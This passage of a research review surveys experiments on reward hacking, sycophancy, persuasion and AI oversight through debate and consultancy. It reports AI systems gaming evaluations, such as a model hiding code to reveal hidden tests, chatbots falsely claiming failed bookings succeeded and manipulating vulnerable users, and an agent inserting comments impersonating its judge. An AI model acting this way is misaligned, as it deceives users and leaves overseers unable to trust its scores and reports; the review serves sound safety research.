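An early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), suggested that exploitation can start suddenly as agents become more capable. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. In a traffic simulation, the true goal might combine short journeys with gentle acceleration, and the flawed reward might give the two the wrong weights. They trained agents of different capacities on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capacity passed a certain point, and the true reward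 dropped. Tests on weaker agents would not have revealed the problem. However, these agents were exploiting formulas and had no evaluator to persuade.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models and found no such effect of size. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and used these to score outputs during training. They then used the gold model's own scores as the measure of the outputs' true quality.

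As training went on, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's outputs from where they began. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly exploitation eats into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

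d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Training beyond d* makes the outputs worse, while the scores the judge gives them keep rising. Larger judges had a smaller β and about the same α, so output quality peaked later and at a higher level.

Gao and colleagues trained agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same judge to see whether the agent's size mattered. Both agents' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the start, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger agent to exploit the judge faster. They got similar results with a much larger judge.

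The larger agent started from a higher gold score and improved less during training. Because the gap between the two scores was the same for both agents, a somewhat larger share of the larger agent's gain must have been unearned, even though its outputs were better overall. The results can therefore look reassuring if one compares total scores, but slightly worrying if one compares gains.

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and thought their models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. Their set-up also leaves out the errors people make when an output only appears to match what they want, which is the kind of error persuasion exploits.

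Some later evidence suggests that weaker models exploit the judge in cruder ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality similarly rose and then fell under these methods, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Stronger models might rely less on such features because they have learned what makes an answer good, or because they have found subtler ways to please the judge.

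*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared agents of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. The judge always had 4 billion parameters, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model rated the stories. When the judge reasoned before each verdict, the two smallest agents were still near their best ratings when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter agent's ratings peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter agent's around step 130, and both then declined. When the judge gave verdicts without reasoning, larger agents earned higher ratings.

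The earlier peaks are consistent with stronger agents finding a judge's weaknesses sooner. But even with the reasoning judge, the 8-billion agent had the highest peak, so stopping its training in time would have produced the best stories. Raychev and colleagues say that the curves do not identify a cause. The ratings also come from a model trained on Reddit votes and may not match what readers would think. In one run with the judge that did not reason, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage began with the same line, which a human reader would probably tire of quickly.

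Exploitation can also badly distort the score of a more recent and much more capable model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR summarises performance as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

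| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The ratio between the first and the last is also not the share of success that came from cheating, because a few long tasks can change a time horizon greatly. The figures do show that a scorer who missed the cheating would have reached a very different view of the model.

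GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic tools. METR judged it not significantly more capable than other leading models, so training and the wording of the prompts may explain more of the difference than capability does. METR notes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The detected rate also depends on how well the evaluator can detect cheating, and METR warns that if future models seem to misbehave less often, they may have learned to avoid being caught.

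This kind of cheating games a scorer without persuading anyone. It affects a human evaluator when she relies on the scorer's result, such as when she approves a program because it passes its tests.

### Feedback from the people using the system

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its output. Training can then reward only tricks that work on raters in general. A user who rates a chatbot has just told it about herself, which lets it fit its approach to her weaknesses. This advantage comes from information about the user, so the chatbot can have it even when it has no more information about the subject than she does.

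In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Lang and colleagues found the same incentive when an agent could keep failed installations out of its log.

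In another setting, users described a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. When Williams and colleagues reduced these susceptible users to 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the background descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

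The average gain from this behaviour was tiny. If 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation wins approval from all of them while honest advice wins it from none, manipulating only those users raises overall approval by 2 percentage points. The models still learned to manipulate these users, so a model can learn manipulation even when the average payoff is small. Averages also make the manipulation hard to notice after training. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

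These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so even a myopic agent could have learned to manipulate the users. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, though they attribute this to unstable training.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples changed little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings but not from steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. A stronger check may therefore shift the reward from one form of manipulation to another instead of removing it.

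The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so greater size evidently didn't prevent it. But they had not tuned the training equally well for every model, so the results don't show whether manipulation increases with size. A bigger weakness of the experiments is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what kind of behaviour would please these users. The experiments show how training on feedback from such users affects models, but not how many real people resemble them.

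A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on real users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and found that the model had become eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

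The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither explanation comes from a controlled comparison. The episode also provides little evidence about the capability gap, since the faulty update and the version that replaced it were both GPT‑4o.

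It is more informative about how approval can mislead developers. The automatic evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users had responded well. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers who check a few outputs by hand might be misled like any other evaluator, but at OpenAI the people checking by hand were the ones who noticed a problem. The trial could not correct for what the model had learned from the ratings, because it relied on approval from the same kind of users.

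## Experiments that vary the strength of the agent

A more direct test is to give the same judge advisers of different strengths and compare its verdicts. Researchers usually do this in one of two set-ups, called consultancy and debate.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying is harder than telling the truth when a capable opponent can object.

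As an invented example, suppose a judge who has not read a science-fiction story has to say why its captain turned his ship around. She can answer that the ship was low on fuel or that a crew member was missing, and the second answer is right. A consultant that has read the story argues for the first. It quotes a line in which the fuel gauge drops below a third, and a tool confirms that the line appears in the story. The judge asks whether the captain was worried about fuel. The consultant quotes him telling the crew that they can't go on like this, which the tool also confirms. The judge accepts the wrong answer, even though both quotations are real.

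In a debate, the opposing adviser can quote the engineer's remark that a third of a tank would take them home twice over, and then the captain's order to search for the missing man. The judge no longer has to think of the right question, because the opponent has a reason to find the lines the first adviser left out. If the opponent is too weak to find those lines, the debate may help the judge no more than the consultancy did.

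In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where an agent also makes its case unopposed. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers choose which answer the adviser argues for, assigning it the right one half the time and the wrong one the other half.

This holds the agent's accuracy, p, at one half, so any extra approval a stronger agent wins comes from arguing better, not from being right more often. But assigning wrong answers only measures how well an agent can mislead a judge when told to. An agent free to choose might prefer the right answer because it is easier to defend.

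With p at one half, the approval model gives a simple way to read the results. Let J be the judge's accuracy, the fraction of verdicts that are right. Then

J = ½(1 − r) + ½(1 − f)

and the judge's discernment is 2J − 1. An accuracy of 54%, for example, means that the judge accepts right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Subtracting J from the approval rate A gives

f = A − J + ½

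If a stronger consultant wins more approval while the judge becomes less accurate, the false-acceptance rate must have risen.

### Advisers selected for persuasiveness

Slides from *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) report that experienced human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, helped judges reach 84% accuracy on questions about stories the judges had not read. Language models had not helped judges in this way when they debated, so researchers looked for ways to make the models argue better.

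In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained debaters with reinforcement learning and trained the judge, also a language model, alongside them. Each debate lasted a single turn. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call its results promising, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Because the judge was learning at the same time, any change in accuracy would have been hard to attribute to stronger debaters alone.

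In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made advisers more persuasive without training them. An adviser wrote several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Some advisers also revised their arguments in response to another model's criticism. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, but Khan and Hughes's judges could not see the stories.

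Under consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Since approval rose while accuracy fell, the false-acceptance rate must have risen.

Under debate, the opposite happened. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 versions of the debaters by how often they won in a tournament, then had each version debate a copy of itself. The judge reached more accurate verdicts with the higher-ranked versions, because greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. The table shows the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive advisers.

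| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room for the arguments for wrong answers to improve. In a debate, an opponent can expose some of the new tricks. The stronger consultants did not win by writing more, because the researchers capped every transcript at 900 words. Writing more may have helped the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

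The decline under consultancy is the clearest sign so far that a stronger agent can make a judge accept more wrong answers. The consultant became stronger here only through selection among its arguments. This gave it no new knowledge, and its information advantage over the judge, access to the story, stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers select harder for approval, which may differ from what happens when an agent becomes more capable in general. GPT-4-Turbo also acted as the judge in this comparison, so the selection may have exploited preferences specific to that model. The human judges saw only one strength of consultant, so it is unknown whether their accuracy would have fallen in the same way.

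The truth's growing advantage in debate may not carry over to ordinary conversation either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for a true claim helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, and suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, pointed out in an online discussion that their team had tested the link between stronger debaters and accurate verdicts only on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. They compared five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with the best of four arguments selected. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when only the debaters could read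 the source article. On most of the other tasks, debater strength made little difference, perhaps because the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

Selecting the best of four arguments seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues did not vary the consultant's strength, so their study does not test the decline that Khan and colleagues found under consultancy.

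### Judges who follow strong and weak advisers alike

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) moved from stories to disputed claims about Covid-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued for an assigned side and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources.

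Consultancy barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%, while debate raised it from 63.2% to 70.1%. The session counts that Rahman and colleagues report give a false-acceptance rate of 63% under consultancy, since people ended up agreeing with the consultant in 144 of the 230 sessions in which it was wrong. They ended up agreeing with it in 183 of the 218 sessions (84%) in which it was right. People who began with the right answer switched about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

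All of these people faced the same model. Rahman and colleagues varied the consultant's strength in tests that used two language models as judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, and added claims about climate change. GPT-4o judged more accurately with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, while Qwen followed strong and weak consultants about equally. Both judges did much worse when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

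GPT-4o's improvement doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Khan and colleagues found, because Rahman and colleagues used a more capable consultant instead of selecting one consultant's most persuasive arguments. Greater general ability may help a consultant explain a right answer as much as disguise a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues' consultants could also cite published sources, which may have given those arguing for the right answer more evidence to use.

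Qwen's result may instead mean that a stronger consultant has little to gain when the judge already accepts whatever a weak one tells it. Extra persuasive skill would then help most against judges of middling ability, who resist a poor argument but not a good one. Two judges are too few to establish this, but it would explain why widening the gap sometimes has no effect on the verdict.

### When the adviser picks its side

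An experiment that assigns the agent its answer doesn't show whether the agent would argue for a wrong answer if it had the choice. Kenton and colleagues studied this with what they call open consultancy. They asked the consultant each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it had given, so that it always argued for its own answer.

The judge found the consultant about equally convincing when its answer was right and when it was wrong. The judge's discernment was therefore close to zero, so greater accuracy would have gained the consultant almost no extra approval. With such a judge, the share of approval that goes to wrong answers is about equal to the consultant's error rate.

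Part of this result may come from the questions. A question that misleads a strong adviser probably has a tempting wrong answer, which the judge might have chosen without hearing any argument. In the assigned version, by contrast, the judge hears a case for each answer to the same question.

When Kenton and colleagues added an opponent, the judge accepted slightly fewer of the adviser's right answers but rejected far more of its wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, the judge was still more accurate overall without the opponent, because the adviser was right often enough that following it was a good policy. Developers who look only at overall accuracy could therefore prefer the setup that is worse at catching errors.

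A toy experiment with images tested choosing an answer because it will win, rather than because one believes it. The experimenters divided small images into 36 cells and trained a simple neural network, the judge, to identify an image from four random cells. The consultant, which could see the whole image, named one of ten classes, such as a digit or an item of clothing, and revealed the four cells that would best support its claim. Its only aim was to make the judge confident in that class, whether or not it was correct.

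To vary the consultant's strength, the experimenters ranked all 58,905 possible sets of four cells by how confident each would make the judge. The strongest consultant always revealed the top set. Weaker ones picked at random from a larger group, such as the top hundred or the top thousand, and the weakest picked at random from all the sets. Each consultant named the class that would do best on average, given how it would pick its cells.

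In the debate version, an opponent took turns revealing cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence. The table shows selection accuracy, which is how often the agent named the true class. The "altered" images are those from which simple statistical differences between the classes had been removed.

| Images | Weakest consultant | Strongest consultant | Strongest agents in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
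| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Colour photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The consultant's selection accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, while debate stayed within about 4 points of the weakest consultant. The strongest consultant always got the judge to agree with it, so on the altered digits 28% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. The consultant chose those wrong answers itself because they scored better, so this is the most direct demonstration here of an incentive to mislead that grows with the agent's strength.

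This happens because the true class usually does best on average across many sets of cells, but for some images a few unusual sets make the judge very confident in a wrong class. A weak consultant reveals cells almost at random and cannot count on finding one of those sets, so it does best by naming the true class. A strong consultant can always find them, though an opponent who controls half the cells can usually stop it from using them.

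Strength in this experiment means only the ability to search for misleading evidence. Even the weakest consultant knew exactly how the judge would react to every set of cells. Real agents that get better at searching usually get better at the task as well. The result also depends on random evidence being informative, as four random patches of a picture often are. Four random lines from a novel would rarely explain why a captain turned back.

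The judge had also learned from random cells and never adjusted to an adviser that picked them. When the experimenters trained new judges on the cells the agents chose, and let those judges see the class the consultant named, the consultant named the true class for 75% of the altered clothing images, compared with 51% before. Debate then had no meaningful advantage. The comparison is imperfect because those consultants searched only 1,296 sets of cells per image. Still, the result agrees with Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, in which a judge who knows how the other side selects its evidence can limit the damage. An experiment with a toy judge can show that this mechanism works, but not whether people would learn to adjust in the same way.

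### A gap measured in rating points

These experiments compare a few advisers at a time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried instead to fit a curve showing how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the strengths of the agent and its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between an agent (Houdini) and an overseer (the Guard), and gave each model a rating in each role.

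The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating E_G and the agent has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points below wins about 1% of the time.

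Engels and colleagues also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's skill at a game to depend on this general rating in three stages. Below some level, the model cannot play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises linearly with its general rating. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and its game rating levels off.

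Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and then 21, whatever the opponent does. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game and matched the programs against each other. The ratings showed a low plateau, a rise and a high plateau where models had found the winning strategy, though some weaker models did not fit the curve.

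On the rising part, the slope determines how much each side gains from greater general ability. Let m_H be the agent's slope and m_G the overseer's. If the overseer has general rating g and the agent is Δ points above it, the agent's lead in the game is

c + (m_H − m_G)g + m_H Δ

where c is a constant that depends on how much the game favours the agent. The formula separates two ways in which the contest can change. If the agent improves and the overseer does not, the lead grows by m_H for each extra point of Δ. If both improve by the same amount, Δ stays fixed and the lead grows only if the agent's slope is steeper.

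Engels and colleagues found that how quickly each side improves with general ability depends on the game. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one hidden killer, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. Oversight of this kind would get easier if overseers' general ability rose as fast as agents', and harder if it fell behind. In a game about hidden flaws in code, the agent's performance rose faster with general ability than the overseer's, so oversight would get harder even if both gained general ability at the same rate.

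In the coding experiment, however, more capable agents won more often because they were better at writing a flaw that worked and still passed the program's ordinary tests. They were no better at hiding it, since the overseer was no less likely to notice a working flaw when a more capable agent had written it.

In debate, the two debaters counted as the agent and the judge as the overseer. The judge's rating rose with general ability on most question sets, but the debaters' rating stayed flat. A stronger model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer, and the two effects seem to cancel out. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped the judge a lot, Kenton and colleagues that they helped a little, and Engels and colleagues that they made almost no difference. None of the three found that stronger debaters made the judge worse. But Engels and colleagues used only 20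 questions from each set and did not test consultancy, where nothing would offset the stronger model's case for a wrong answer.

The general ratings also measure capability through approval, since a model earns a high rating on Chatbot Arena when users prefer its replies. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect skill at pleasing people. If so, some of the models they count as more capable may only be more persuasive.

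### A chain of overseers

An overseer might cope with a large capability gap by dividing it into stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of a model that is stronger still. Each contest is less uneven than a single contest across the whole gap, but the overseer at each stage has to win, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

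Whether splitting the gap into stages helps depends on which side the game favours when the agent and overseer are equally able. Suppose the agent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides. If the game gives an equally able overseer a 400-point advantage, the overseer wins a single contest 50% of the time. With two stages, each with a 200-point gap, it has a 76% chance of winning each stage and a 58% chance of winning both. If the game favours neither side, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning a single contest. With two stages, it has a 24% chance of winning each and about a 6% chance of winning both.

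Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to the slopes they had measured and picked the number of stages with the best odds of success. At a gap of 400 general points, they estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in a role-played escape from an AI company.

Debate looks far safer than Mafia partly because guessing succeeds more often in Debate. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while villagers who play at random almost never win. At this gap, the judge in a debate is estimated to do almost no better than guessing. The experimenters told the agents which side to take in every game, so the figures describe how contests would turn out if an agent tried to win. They don't measure how often an agent would try to deceive the judge.

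Nobody played these chains of games. The calculation assumes that each stage is independent and that the straight lines continue beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart, so a 400-point gap is outside the tested range. Oversight would be easier than the estimates suggest if agents plateau first, or if the game is simple enough for both sides to play perfectly. If overseers plateau first, as human judges might, each further improvement in the agent would add to its lead.

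## Experiments that strengthen the judge

Developers can also narrow the capability gap by helping the judge. An aid that lowers her false-acceptance rate doesn't necessarily make her a better judge, because she may just be rejecting more answers of every kind. Suppose she accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, then starts rejecting a third of what she used to accept, regardless of quality. She now accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Her false-acceptance rate has fallen by 20 points, but her discernment, the difference between the two rates, has also fallen, from 30 points to 20, so the agent gains less from honest work.

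### People checking code on their own

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people oversee a coding agent when they have no help. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used the agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's program had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

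Participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects (61%) unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher for the defects they fixed.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often too general to help. In 29 of the 43 failures, they relied on the automatic checks alone or added only generic ones, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they tested for the wrong problem, in five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

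Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect, but they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

After three tasks, all participants saw how their programs had really done. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, and one said the results had made him suspect a trap. This fits the theory's prediction that a judge does better when she knows how often the agent is wrong. But because everyone saw the results, practice could also explain the improvement.

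Any extra wariness may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

The researchers planted these defects, and nobody had trained the agent to hide them, so the false-acceptance rate can be around 60% even when the agent is under no pressure to persuade.

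### Arguments for one side and for both

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people judge answers. High-school graduates saw answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The five groups of 25 people differed in what accompanied the answer. Discernment is in percentage points.

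| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

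In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, while two-sided ones lowered it to 46.9%. They conclude that one-sided explanations create false trust and two-sided ones reduce it. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that definition every kind of explanation produced less false trust than no explanation. Even one-sided explanations improved discernment, because they raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones.

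Comparing approval of answers with and without the one-sided argument gives a rough estimate of the payoff from persuasion. The argument raised approval by 8.7 points, and nearly four fifths of that gain came from correct answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, almost all of the gain came from wrong answers. The results may differ because nobody had trained the model here against these judges or a reward that imitated them.

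Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. On problems people thought they could solve with more time, the one-sided argument cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 51.0% to 37.3%. On problems they could not solve at all, it barely changed that share (54.3% to 53.6%), while the two-sided argument cut it to 45.9%. An argument for the answer may help only a judge who can follow it well enough to notice when it fails.

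### Rival solutions and independent critics

A debate also gives the judge both sides, but in Elasky and Nakasako's first experiments, published in February 2026, it led the judge to accept wrong solutions far more often. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming problem, then debated the solutions. The judge, the smaller and weaker GPT-5-nano, could accept both solutions, one or neither. It accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each came with its author's defence, and 90% after a debate.

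Most of the damage occurred when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after two separate defences. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge inferred from two confident debaters answering each other's objections that one of them must be right. Because the debaters were right about 84% of the time, the share of approvals that went to wrong answers rose less. If the judge accepted every right answer, that share would go from about 5% without a transcript to 15% after a debate.

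In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) then changed the format so that one copy of a model proposed a solution and another acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether to accept the solution. On programming problems and logic puzzles, this worked better than consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. It did not help the two weakest judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B.

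Elasky and colleagues report that acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairs, with little change in mistaken rejections. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, in which case the false-acceptance rate fell much further. A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives the changes in accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Let x be the rise in acceptance of right answers and y the fall in acceptance of wrong ones. Then

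change in accuracy = px + (1 − p)y

change in balanced accuracy = (x + y)/2

For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, p is 0.737 and the two changes are 7.6 and 14.3 points. Solving for x and y shows that the judge's acceptance of right answers barely changed, while its false-acceptance rate fell by about 28 points. By the same calculation, the rate fell by roughly 27 points for the Gemini pair and 23 for the Claude pair on logic puzzles. The critic therefore made the judge considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more likely to reject any answer.

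The two sets of experiments disagree partly because of their formats. A debater defending its own solution has little reason to point out that both solutions are wrong, whereas a critic can object to the only solution presented. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiments also included a version with one solution and a critic, and debate beat consultancy in only 1 of all 16 conditions. The judges were also weak. Qwen3-4B judged in both sets, and debate did not reliably help it in either. The researchers later abandoned the original programming benchmark because too many of its answer labels were unreliable.

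### A capability floor for judges

Elasky and colleagues found that only the successful pairs had both a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's claims. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony instead of testing them.

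The team describes this as a capability floor, below which debate does not help the judge. The floor seems to depend on the task, since gpt-oss-20B did benefit from debate on mathematics problems. The exact conditions are uncertain because the team tested only a handful of model pairs. If there is such a floor, a judge who cannot check a stronger critic's better objections gains little from them, and this is most likely to happen on tasks where the agent is furthest ahead.

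Even judges above the floor may rely heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall fell from 87.5% to 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Those questions were probably also harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's verdict without really checking it, although it appeared to do its own checking in nearly every transcript they reviewed. If they are right, an agent that can fool the critic would usually fool the judge too. The critic may also miss the same errors as the agent, because it is a copy of the agent.

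In the mathematics experiments, the judge for all three pairs of models scored worse after reading the author's unopposed defence than after seeing the solution alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate restored the score to about the level the judge had reached with no arguments, so its advantage over consultancy came from undoing the effect of persuasion.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. On the programming and logic tasks, the judges that benefited gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement.

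### Training the agent against a critic

In those experiments, the models did not learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a judge's verdicts to train a model on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward in place of human raters. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The agent, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, and the gap widened as training continued.

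In the baseline, the agent wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes favoured the solution, the agent earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the baseline, reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable and the agent's accuracy eventually fell. The agent learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

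Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. With p for accuracy, A for approval and D for discernment, it equals

MCC = D √( p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A)) )

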